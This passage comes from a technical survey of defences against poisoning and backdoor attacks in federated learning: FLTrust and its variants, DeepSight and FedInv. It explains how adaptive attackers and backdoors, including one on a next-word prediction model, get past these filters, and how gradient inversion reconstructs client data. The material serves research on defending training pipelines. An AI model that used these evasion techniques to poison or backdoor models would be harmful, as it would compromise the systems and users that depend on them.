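| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

FLTrust under attack never did more than 0.04 worse than FedAvg without an attack. The backdoor attack succeeded at most 3% of the time, but it relies on enlarging updates, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that enlargement. This kind of backdoor should therefore be the easiest for FLTrust to stop. In FedInv's tests, FLTrust did poorly against backdoors.

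In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the server update and every client's update. The attacker starts with the updates from the median attack and improves them one at a time, nudging each in a random direction, measuring how much further the aggregate moves the wrong way, and adjusting the update accordingly. On MNIST-0.1, FLTrust's error was still 0.04 with 60% malicious clients. FLTrust withstood up to 60% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 40% on HAR. The paper gives inconsistent limits for MNIST-0.5, 90% in one passage and "over 40%" in another.

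These limits are far beyond what Krum can tolerate in theory. In FLTrust, an honest client's score depends only on its own update and the server's, so adding malicious clients doesn't lower it. But the attack may not have been very strong. It adjusted each malicious update 100 times, using one random direction each time, in a network with more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

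In the six-client example, such an attack could have M send (3, −3). This update has a cosine of 0.71 with the server update and gets about 15% of the weight. The aggregate becomes about (0.91, 0.01), so M has removed nearly all the movement in the second parameter that the honest updates would have produced. FLTrust guarantees that the aggregate is never longer than the server update and always has a positive component along it, but it limits movement in other directions much less.

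### When the root dataset is biased

A trusted update helps only if it points in the right direction. If the root dataset consisted mostly of data like E's and produced a server update of (0, 1), E would get 69% of the weight, D 25% and A 7%. The server would exclude B and C along with M.

Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. Each cell gives the error without an attack, followed by the worst error under attack:

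| Share from one class | MNIST-0.1 | MNIST-0.5 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unbiased) | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.34 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

FLTrust works with moderate bias in the root dataset. At 60% bias, however, the MNIST-0.1 model is accurate without an attack, but its accuracy collapses under one. Checking accuracy only without an attack would therefore not reveal that the root dataset was inadequate. The dataset's size mattered less. On MNIST-0.5, 100 examples were enough, and using up to 500 brought only slight improvements.

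The root dataset must also be free of poisoned examples. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the examples come from the internet or if an insider tampers with them. They consider the risk manageable because a company can have its own employees produce and label 100 examples.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem. It claims to limit how far the trained model can end up from the best possible model, w*, for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that:

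1. The expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least μ and so has a single minimum. Its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
2. Gradients from individual examples rarely take extreme values. The constant σ₁ measures their spread at w*.
3. The clients' datasets and the root dataset are all independent samples from one distribution.
4. Each client takes one gradient step per round.

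None of the six experiments meets all these conditions. The five experiments on image datasets used neural networks, which have non-convex losses. The HAR experiment used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, but its clients are different people whose data differ.

After t rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem gives

‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁ / ρ,

where

Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2 / |D₀|) √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ)),

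ρ = 1 − ( √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL ).

Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters, and Δ₂ is another error term that shrinks as the root dataset grows. The first part of the bound should fade as training continues, leaving the second part, which more training does not reduce.

The floor grows with √(d/|D₀|). For a model with a million parameters and 100 root examples, Δ₁ is about 189 times σ₁. Reducing Δ₁ to σ₁ would take about 3.6 million root examples, far too many for a root dataset that is meant to be small. So even if the theorem held for neural networks, it would not explain why 100 examples work so well in the experiments.

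The proof also has a more basic problem. For the first part of the bound to fade, 1 − ρ must be less than 1. The proof sets the learning rate to α = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term of ρ, 2αL, equal to μ/L. Then

1 − ρ ≥ √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + μ/L.

Since μ can't exceed L, the right-hand side is always greater than 1. If μ/L is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.10, so the first part of the bound grows by at least about 10% in every round. Changing the learning rate α doesn't help, because the same argument gives a factor of √(1 − αμ + α²L²) + 2αL, which exceeds 1 for any positive α.

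The difficulty starts with a lemma that allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, even when the server update is perfect. An error that large could reverse the aggregate's direction. A tighter lemma might give a useful result when the share of malicious clients is limited, but not when every client can be malicious. If every client sends the same vector at 89 degrees to the server update, they all get the same tiny trust score. The scores cancel when the server divides by their sum, and the model takes a full-length step in the attackers' direction.

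### Newer tests and variants

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust on a model that already worked well. They trained an image classifier centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, then had ten clients with non-IID data fine-tune only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. The server kept 1,000 of the original training images as its root dataset. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their images, labelled them as doughnuts and otherwise trained normally. The table shows the results after 50 rounds:

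| Malicious clients | Their weight, FedAvg | Their weight, FLTrust | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded a client in these tests. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, because most of a malicious client's data was clean and its update mostly agreed with the server's. Honest clients averaged about 0.4, an angle of about 66 degrees from the server update, so they were much less closely aligned with it than clients A to D in the example. Malicious clients averaged between 0.16 and 0.29 across the poisoning tests.

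The attack success rate fell by much more than the malicious clients' weight, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the difference to the rescaling. With half the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection, as the 89-degree example suggests.

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, started from the official FLTrust code and got accuracies close to the original ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on the harder images of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached only 53% without an attack, compared with 82% in the original paper, and fell to 32% under the Krum attack, which had made no difference in the original tests. They suspect that the original work used an undisclosed starting model or extra processing of the images.

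Rassou and Gonzalez's system, FoggyTrust, divides clients into groups with similar data and gives each group its own root dataset. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within each group, and a central server combines the results. Compared with FLTrust, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 48% under the Krum attack, but lowered it from 53% to 50% under label flipping. FoggyTrust had an advantage in this comparison because it used ten root datasets of 100 examples each, while FLTrust used one. When Rassou and Gonzalez split a single set of 100 examples among the ten groups, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96% to 79%.

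Further tests used photographs from wildlife cameras at three African sites, with 30 clients and 200 rounds. Plain FedAvg did best in all three tests, including the two with attacks. Under the attack designed for medians, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 64% to 43%, while FoggyTrust's fell from 65% to 60%. Even photographs from one site vary greatly with weather, light and camera position, which may make any single reference unreliable.

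BR-DRAG, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, changes how the server uses its reference r. Instead of giving less weight to an update that points elsewhere, it turns the update towards r:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) (‖r‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ + λᵢ r, with λᵢ = c (1 − cos(gᵢ, r)).

The constant c sets the strength of the correction, and all the corrected updates get equal weight in the average. With r = (1, 0) and c = 0.5, E's update becomes about (0.52, 0.59), so it keeps part of its unusual direction. M's update becomes (0.99, 0.00), almost a copy of the server's. The average is about (0.91, 0.16), which is 8 degrees from the honest mean.

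Xiao and colleagues report that BR-DRAG beat FLTrust by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 when 30% of the clients reversed their updates. The test may not have been fair. Their formula for the FLTrust baseline keeps the length of each client's update and replaces its direction with the server's, which is the opposite of what FLTrust does. They also used 3,000 root examples by default, 30 times as many as Cao and colleagues.

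BR-DRAG has a convergence proof that covers non-convex losses and non-IID data with any share of malicious clients. The proof assumes that honest updates agree with the reference on average, and it requires the server to choose c based on the number and direction of malicious updates. A real server doesn't know either, and the experiments used c = 0.5.

Two other variants address who should hold the root dataset. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FL-OA* that privacy rules often prevent the server from collecting suitable data. They have an outside organisation hold the root dataset and score the updates, using only the most important parameters because distances distinguish vectors less well in high dimensions. Somebody must still have suitable clean data, and the clients' individual updates now go to a second organisation. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a decentralised system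 in which participants evaluate one another on a public benchmark. With 20% of clients reversing their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust. A public benchmark means the server doesn't have to collect private data, but attackers can study the benchmark too.

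## How does DeepSight inspect a model's output layer?

FLTrust and its variants need clean data. Krum and FLAME don't, but they can only detect that an update is unusual, and an honest client with unusual data may look much like an attacker. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen et al., 2022) tries to separate the two cases by estimating from each update what kind of data the client trained on. It targets backdoors, and assumes that honest clients train on varied data while a client that plants a backdoor trains on many examples with the same wrong label.

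### The attacker's dilemma

An attacker can choose how much of a malicious client's training data to poison. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants a phone keyboard to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from astoria tastes". If half of the client's training data is this sentence, the local model learns the backdoor thoroughly. But then half of the words it learns to predict come from just five in a vocabulary of 50,000, and this concentration leaves traces in the update.

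If the attacker poisons only a small share of the data, the update looks ordinary but carries a weak backdoor, which the honest updates dilute in the average. The attacker could compensate by enlarging the update, up to tenfold if 10 of 100 clients are malicious. DeepSight prevents this by clipping long updates to the median length, as FLAME does. The weak backdoor then has little effect, and poisoning more data to strengthen it would make the update visible to the filter.

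Rieger and colleagues tested this on models that detect attacks on household devices. Clipping alone stopped the backdoor when the share of poisoned data was low but failed when it was high. They conclude that an attacker needs to poison at least 20% of a client's data to get past clipping. An attacker can also make the data more varied by planting several backdoors at once, but several are harder for a model to learn than one. Without a defence, the attack success rate fell from 100% for one backdoor to 42% for four.

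The argument works only if clipping and averaging stop every backdoor that is too weak for the filter to detect. The design does not guarantee this, so the case for DeepSight depends on experiments.

### What the server measures

A classifier's output layer has one neuron for each class, with a bias and weights that connect it to the previous layer. A training example changes the neuron of its class the most, so the changes roughly indicate the labels in a client's data. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) similarly reports that the output-layer gradients for the two classes involved in a label flip are especially useful for telling attackers from honest clients.

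DeepSight first measures how much each neuron changed. For class c, the update energy is

E_c = |Δb_c| + Σₕ |Δw_c,ₕ|,

where Δb_c is the change in the neuron's bias and Δw_c,ₕ is the change in its weight from neuron h of the previous layer. The server then squares the energies and divides by their sum, which gives the normalised update energies, or NEUPs:

NEUP_c = E_c² / Σⱼ Eⱼ².

The NEUPs of one update add up to 1. Squaring the energies makes the largest ones stand out. If an attacker multiplies the whole update by ten, every energy grows tenfold and the factor cancels, so enlarging or clipping an update doesn't change its NEUPs.

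To measure how varied the labels are, the server counts the classes whose NEUP isn't negligible next to the largest one. With P classes, the threshold is

ξ = max(0.01, 1/P) · max_c NEUP_c,

and the number of classes with a NEUP above ξ is the update's number of Threshold Exceedings. Two updates to a ten-class model show the difference:

| Energies | NEUPs | Threshold | Exceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
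| 10 once, 2 nine times | 0.735 once, 0.029 nine times | 0.074 | 1 |
| Equal for all ten classes | 0.1 ten times | 0.01 | 10 |

With ten classes, a neuron counts only if its energy exceeds about 32% of the largest, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32. With 100 or more classes, the threshold is 10%.

The third measure, division differences or DDifs, looks at the model's predictions. Training on many examples of one label tends to raise that label's probability on other inputs too, even meaningless ones. The server can therefore do without real data and feed the same 20,000 random inputs to the global model w and to client i's local model wᵢ. For each class c it computes

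DDif_c = (1/20,000) Σₘ f(sₘ; wᵢ)_c / f(sₘ; w)_c,

where f(sₘ; w)_c is the probability that model w gives class c on random input sₘ. A DDif of 3 means that training on the client's data tripled the probability of that class on average. Clients with similar data should have similar DDifs.

### From measurements to a decision

In each round the server does the following:

1. It counts each update's Threshold Exceedings and labels the update suspicious if the count is at most half the median across all clients. This is the rule in the paper's pseudocode. The text has "below" instead, which gives a different answer when the count is exactly half.
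2. It runs HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses, separately on the cosine distances between the updates' output-layer biases, on the NEUPs and on the DDifs. It clusters the DDifs three times, each time with new random inputs.
3. It combines the results. Each clustering gives a pair of clients a distance of 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they don't. The server averages the three DDif distances, then averages the result with the cosine and NEUP distances. A pair that only one of the DDif clusterings separates gets a combined distance of 1/9. HDBSCAN then runs once more on the combined distances to produce the final clusters.
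4. It rejects every cluster in which a third or more of the updates are suspicious. It keeps all the updates in the other clusters, including any suspicious ones.
5. It clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them with equal weights.

Unlike FLAME, DeepSight can keep several clusters of any size. It should therefore keep the update of an honest client with unusual but varied data, even if that update is far from all the others. The server doesn't label an update suspicious as long as it has enough exceedings.

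DeepSight is only partly a cosine method. The server computes cosine distance only between the updates' changes to the output-layer biases, which have one value per class. For the CIFAR-10 image model, that is ten of about nine million parameters. Cosine distance makes up a third of the combined distance and plays no part in deciding which updates are suspicious.

### The original evaluation

Rieger and colleagues ran their main comparison on two tasks. In the first, clients trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and 10 of the 100 clients in a round were malicious. In the second, 100 clients trained a detector of attacks on a smart weather station, and 25 were malicious, with half of their data poisoned. The attackers used constrain-and-scale, as in FLAME's tests. The table gives the attack success rate, which the paper calls backdoor accuracy, and the share of rejected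 clients that were malicious:

| Defence | Reddit: attack success | Reddit: rejected clients that were malicious | Device traffic: attack success | Device traffic: rejected clients that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Krum | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 24.2% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| FLGuard (an early version of FLAME) | 0% | 20.4% | 0% | 59.5% |
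| DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

DeepSight rejected all the malicious clients and no honest ones. FLGuard also stopped both attacks, but judging by its figures, it rejected about 39 of the 90 honest clients on Reddit. FLGuard's word-prediction accuracy there was 21.7%, while DeepSight's was 22.6%, the same as the model trained without an attack.

The team also repeated the 200-client test in which FLAME's clustering had rejected only honest clients. DeepSight rejected 61 of the 80 malicious clients and no honest ones, and the attack failed. This is good evidence that DeepSight's filter works better than FLAME's, at least on device traffic.

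The evidence on images is mixed. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, DeepSight reduced the attack success rate on MNIST from 96.3% to 0.3% and identified every client correctly. On CIFAR-10, where the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. But 80% of the accepted clients were honest, the same share as among all clients, and the paper gives no precision figure. This implies that the filter rejected nobody, so clipping and averaging must have stopped the attack without the inspection of the output layer.

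The same happened with one household device, a smart-home gateway, where the filter missed every malicious client. Their updates averaged about 28 exceedings, close to the boundary of 29, while honest updates averaged 57. Across 24 types of device, the average attack success rate fell from 85.8% to zero, while accuracy on normal traffic fell from 97.2% to 96.5%. Some devices lost more accuracy, with a drop from 100% to 83.7% for one brand of light bulb and to 87.5% for a smart speaker. The figures for the weather station are inconsistent. It appears to be the device in the main comparison, where the undefended attack always succeeded, but its undefended success rate in the list of devices is 0%.

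Without an attack, DeepSight slowed training slightly at first, but the model soon came close to the accuracy of the undefended one. With Krum, accuracy levelled off at about 60%.

### Attacks designed for DeepSight

Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the filter works, and they tested several ways around it. Since NEUPs come from the output layer, the attacker could leave that layer unchanged and hide the backdoor in the earlier ones. When they tried this on device traffic, the local model didn't learn the backdoor in as many as 100,000 passes over data that was 90% poisoned. An attacker who controls the client could also train the backdoor into the other layers while letting the output layer change as an honest client's would, but Rieger and colleagues don't report testing this.

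In another attack, malicious clients trained their models to have the same DDifs as honest ones. The DDif clustering did not separate the two, but DeepSight still detected the malicious updates with its other measures. Adding random noise at 36 strengths to the malicious updates also failed, and the strongest noise destroyed the backdoor.

An attacker might do better by raising some weights of a rarely used neuron and lowering others by the same amount. Because energies add up absolute values, this would increase the neuron's energy, and with it the count of exceedings, while the changes might largely cancel out in the model's predictions. The proof that scaling doesn't affect NEUPs doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the attacker multiplies the whole update by one factor. The attacker would still have to get past the clustering.

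DeepSight did not fully stop an edge-case attack, which targets inputs on which the model is already unsure. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 53.1% to 7.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.5% to 80.5%.

### What each part contributes

The best evidence for the dilemma comes from a test on nine types of device. The malicious clients planted between 1 and 13 backdoors at once, using different stages of an attack by the Mirai malware, and poisoned 65% of their data. The table shows the attack success rates after ten rounds:

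| Backdoors | No defence | Clipping only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

Clipping does little against a single backdoor, and the filter does almost nothing against 13, but together they keep the success rate at or below 1.1%. With 13 backdoors, clipping alone left a success rate of 11.5%, and the paper doesn't explain why adding such an ineffective filter lowered it so much.

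Varying the share of poisoned data gave a similar pattern. At 5%, the filter missed every malicious client, and at 8% or 10% it missed 6 of 25. The attack failed at every level tested, from 5% to 100%, because clipping stopped the backdoors that the filter had missed.

Rieger and colleagues also tested the filter's components separately. For the clustering methods, this meant rejecting outliers, much as FLAME does. The table shows the share of malicious clients that each component caught in 5 of the 20 tests:

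| Test | Cosine clustering | DDif clustering | NEUP clustering | Exceedings only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station, 10% of data poisoned | 100% | 63% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Smart plug, 10% poisoned | 0% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Camera, 10% poisoned | 17% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Weather station, three backdoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Reddit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

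Cosine clustering missed every malicious client on the smart plug. DDif clustering wrongly identified the attackers as the majority on Reddit because their updates were very similar, while the honest updates differed widely from each other.

NEUP clustering alone caught every malicious client in all 20 tests, so the table doesn't show that adding cosine distances or DDifs improves detection, although Rieger and colleagues present these results as a reason to combine the measures. The added measures may keep the filter from rejecting honest clients or make it harder to fool, but the table gives no false positive rates. Its figures for 10% poisoned data are also better than the result above, where the filter missed 6 of 25 malicious clients.

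### An honest client with one class

DeepSight needs each honest client to have varied data, though honest clients no longer have to resemble each other. Suppose the six clients from the earlier examples train a ten-class image model. A to D hold balanced data and have ten exceedings each. E is honest but holds only pictures of cats, and M is planting a backdoor. If E and M each have one exceeding, the median is 10, the boundary is 5, and the server labels both suspicious.

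E's low count follows from how an ordinary classifier learns. Training on a picture of a cat pushes the output neuron for cats up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to "cat", and pushes every other output neuron down in proportion to its own class's probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the upward push equals all the downward pushes combined. If the client trains only on cats with plain gradient descent, and the layer before the output has no negative values (as in many image networks), the energy for cats equals the other nine energies combined. At most three of those nine can then be more than 32% of it. Counting the cat neuron, E can have at most four exceedings, so the server will label it suspicious whenever the median is eight or more.

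The server could still keep E after the cluster vote. If E were in a cluster with A to D, only one of the five updates would be suspicious, and the server would keep all five. The server rejects a cluster once a third of its updates are suspicious, so E would need to be grouped with at least three unsuspicious updates. If M were also in the cluster, two of the six updates would be suspicious, and the server would reject all six.

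But the clustering is meant to group clients by their data, so it should separate E from A to D. The other clients in E's cluster would most likely also hold only cats, and the server would label them suspicious too. The vote therefore mainly protects a client with ordinary data that gets a low count by accident, and does little for one whose data are narrow. If no other client resembles E, HDBSCAN may leave it outside every cluster, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what happens then. If the server treats E as a cluster of one, it rejects E.

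Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight with 100 clients that each had only one class, so the test doesn't show what happens to a single one-class client among clients with varied data. DeepSight rejected no honest clients on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the boundary adapting to the median, but it also detected none of the 20 malicious clients. If most updates have only one exceeding, the boundary falls to 0.5. Every update has at least one exceeding, because its largest NEUP always exceeds the threshold, so no update can be suspicious. Clipping and averaging again stopped the attack. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave every client three classes, and DeepSight classified between 77% and 87% of clients correctly, depending on the attack.

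In the last round of training, the server averages each cluster separately, including the clusters it rejected, and sends every client the model for its own cluster. A rejected group of cat owners would receive a model that includes their final updates, and attackers would receive one that contains their backdoor. But the updates that the server rejected in earlier rounds never reach the shared model, so other clients don't benefit from the rejected clients' data.

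## How does FedInv compare clients by reconstructed data?

DeepSight takes a few measurements of an update to estimate how varied the client's training data were. In *FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the server goes further and builds a synthetic dataset for each client that would produce roughly the same update. It then compares these datasets instead of the updates.

The FedInv paper gives two reasons for comparing clients by reconstructed data. Attackers can craft poisoned updates that lie close to honest ones, which defeats filters based on the distance between updates. Testing each client's model on clean validation data can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model does well on such data. FedInv needs no clean data, but it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

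### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth with a total mass of one. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the mass moved times how far it moves. For samples x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₘ on a line,

W(x, y) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|,

where γᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. Each xᵢ gives up 1/n in total, each yⱼ receives 1/m, and the minimum is over all plans that satisfy these conditions.

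With many dimensions, finding the best plan is generally expensive, but in one dimension the main task is to sort the samples, as *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) explains. If both samples have n values, the distance is the mean gap between the sorted values:

W(x, y) = (1/n) Σₖ |x₍ₖ₎ − y₍ₖ₎|,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest value of x. For {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5}, the gaps are 0, 0 and 3, so the distance is 1. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that sorting is optimal by swapping pairs. If a plan sends 1 to 5 and 2 to 1, the two moves cross and cover a total of 5. Sending 1 to 1 and 2 to 5 covers only 3. Uncrossing two moves never makes a plan worse, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted order.

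The Wasserstein distance depends on how far values move. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that if every move counted the same regardless of its length, the distance would equal the total variation distance, which measures only how much of the mass differs. The total variation distance from {0, 1, 2} is the same for {0, 1, 5} and {0, 1, 500}, while the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 166.

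Wasserstein distance ignores the order of the values. The lists (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1) are about 2.4 apart in Euclidean distance, but their Wasserstein distance is zero. Ignoring order suits datasets, where the order of the examples means nothing. It would make little sense for the updates themselves, because each position in an update belongs to a particular parameter.

### Building dummy data from an update

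FedInv adapts a privacy attack called gradient inversion. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace the attack to Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a server can sometimes recover a client's training data from its gradient. The attacker starts with random inputs and labels, computes their gradient on the current global model, and adjusts them until this gradient matches the client's.

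For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts wx for an input x. Its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer, so the gradient with respect to w is (wx − y)x. If w = 1 and the client has one example with x = 3 and y = 1, the gradient is 6. If the server uses the correct y = 1, it solves (x − 1)x = 6 and finds that x is either 3 or −2. If it assumes y = 5 instead, it finds 6 or −1, which also give a gradient of 6 although neither is the client's input.

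FedInv makes this kind of wrong guess on purpose. In each round, it builds the dummy data as follows:

1. Client i trains for E passes over its nᵢ examples in batches of size B, which takes Tᵢ = E·nᵢ/B steps. It sends its update gᵢ and reports E and B.
2. The server divides the update by the number of steps. The result, hᵢ = gᵢ / Tᵢ, is the client's equivalent gradient.
3. The server multiplies hᵢ by a scaling factor sᵗ, where t is the number of the round and s is a constant that the operator tunes.
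4. The server takes random dummy inputs x⁰ with random labels y, and leaves the labels fixed. It then adjusts the inputs by gradient descent to minimise

   ‖ ∇ℓ(x, y; w) − sᵗ hᵢ ‖²,

   where ∇ℓ(x, y; w) is the gradient that inputs x and labels y produce on the global model w.
5. It subtracts the starting inputs x⁰, which are the same for every client, from the result.

The scaling factor compensates for updates shrinking as the model converges. Without it, all the equivalent gradients would approach zero late in training and the dummy datasets would look much alike. If s were 1.2, the factor would grow from 1.2 in the first round to about 38 in the twentieth. The factor enlarges every client's equivalent gradient equally, so it also enlarges the random variation that remains when the model has little left to learn.

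Subtracting the starting inputs matters because the Wasserstein distance ignores order. Suppose two dummy inputs start at 0 and 5, and the optimisation leaves them unchanged for one client but swaps their values for another. Both clients end up with {0, 5}, so the distance between their results is zero. After the subtraction, they have {0, 0} and {5, −5}, which are 5 apart.

The published formula appears to have a wrong sign. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, so gᵢ is the sum of the client's gradients multiplied by minus the learning rate. The scaling factor can correct for the learning rate but not for the minus sign. A server that followed the formula literally would look for data that move the model in the opposite direction from the client's data. This may be only a misprint, and the filter might work even with the wrong sign, since it treats all clients alike.

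The equivalent gradient is also an approximation, because each local step starts from slightly different parameters. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) notes that treating the whole update as a gradient at the starting model introduces a bias that grows with the number of steps. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, measured a related error on a client with CIFAR-100 images by comparing the client's average gradient with the gradient at every point along its training path. Even at the closest point, the cosine distance was 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Clients in FedInv's MNIST tests took about 300 steps. The bias would do a filter little harm if it affected all clients equally, but an honest client with more data takes more steps, and its dummy data may look different for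 that reason alone.

### From dummy data to a decision

The server now compares every pair of dummy datasets. For each label c and each input feature d (a pixel, for instance), it collects the values of that feature in all the dummy examples with that label, and computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two clients' values. The total distance is the sum

W(i, j) = Σ꜀ Σ_d W( xᵢ^(c,d), xⱼ^(c,d) ).

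MNIST has 10 labels and 784 pixels, so comparing each pair of clients requires 7,840 small distances. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, which brings the total to about 1.5 million distances. Each distance requires only a sort, so calculating the sum takes much less computation than calculating a single Wasserstein distance between whole images.

However, the sum does not reflect how features combine. Suppose one client's dummy examples for a label are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another's are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature takes the values 0 and 1 in both datasets, so the sum is zero, although no example appears in both. If each client has only one dummy example for a label, each one-dimensional distance is the difference between two numbers, and no sorting is needed.

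Let N be the number of clients and F the largest number of malicious clients that the server is meant to withstand. The server turns the distances into a decision in two stages:

1. For each client, it splits the distances to the other clients into two groups by 2-median clustering, which gathers the values around two medians. It keeps the larger group. If that group has more than N − F members, the server drops those furthest from the median until N − F remain. The client's score is the sum of the distances left.
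2. It splits the clients' scores into two groups in the same way and again keeps the larger one, with at most N − F members. It averages those clients' models with FedAvg's usual weights and excludes everybody else.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four clients, of which the fourth is malicious:

| Client | Distances to the other three | Larger group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.5 |
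| 2 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.8 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.8, 2.7 | 2.8, 2.7 | 5.5 |

The scores 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8 form the larger group, so the server excludes client 4.

The server discards the group with fewer distances, even when those distances are the small ones. With highly non-IID data, very small distances can indicate collusion, as FoolsGold assumes. Suppose 8 of 20 clients collude by sending identical updates. Each colluder has a distance of zero to the other seven and a large distance to the 12 honest clients. If the server added up only the smallest distances, as Krum does, the colluders would get excellent scores. FedInv instead discards the seven zeros as the smaller group and scores each colluder on its distances to the honest clients. Unlike FoolsGold, it doesn't penalise every close resemblance between clients.

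The rule needs F, as Multi-Krum does, and it always excludes at least F clients. A server with 20 clients and F = 8 keeps at most 12, even if all 20 are honest. Zhao and colleagues report that, without malicious clients, FedInv's model converged as well as FedAvg's. Their training examples came from a common pool, and several clients held each class, so the model could still learn a class when some of those clients were excluded. If a client has data that nobody else has, excluding it might prevent the model from learning from that kind of data.

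### The original tests

Zhao and colleagues used 20 clients and 20 rounds of training, with ten local passes per round. In the main tests, eight clients (40%) were malicious. They divided the clients into as many groups as there were classes and sent each training example to its own class's group with probability p = 0.8, which they call the non-IID degree. MNIST has ten classes, so each group was a pair of clients whose data came mostly from one class. For HAR, the motion-sensor dataset, they treated each of 20 users as a class.

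They compared FedInv with FedAvg, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and loss-based rejection, which measures how much each update lowers the loss on a clean validation set and keeps the N − F best. The tests included two backdoor attacks. In BadNet, malicious clients put a trigger and a false label on 8% of their examples and take part in every round. In the other, a model-replacement attack, they enlarge a backdoored update and send it only in the last round. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on clean data:

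| Defence | BadNet, MNIST | BadNet, Fashion-MNIST | Replacement, MNIST | Replacement, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.94% / 95.08% | 85.53% / 76.02% | 91.14% / 93.37% | 78.31% / 78.12% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.84% / 93.37% | 1.34% / 78.74% | 47.25% / 53.50% | 0.94% / 78.84% |
| FLTrust | 87.17% / 94.25% | 55.34% / 76.05% | 1.67% / 90.68% | 3.13% / 75.87% |
| Loss-based rejection | 93.23% / 94.06% | 88.64% / 80.13% | 0.06% / 94.39% | 0.65% / 78.23% |
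| FedInv | 0.07% / 96.02% | 0.92% / 80.88% | 0.04% / 94.97% | 0.62% / 79.02% |

FedInv had the lowest attack success rate in all four tests, but its lead was large only under BadNet on MNIST. In each of the other three tests, at least one rival was within half a percentage point.

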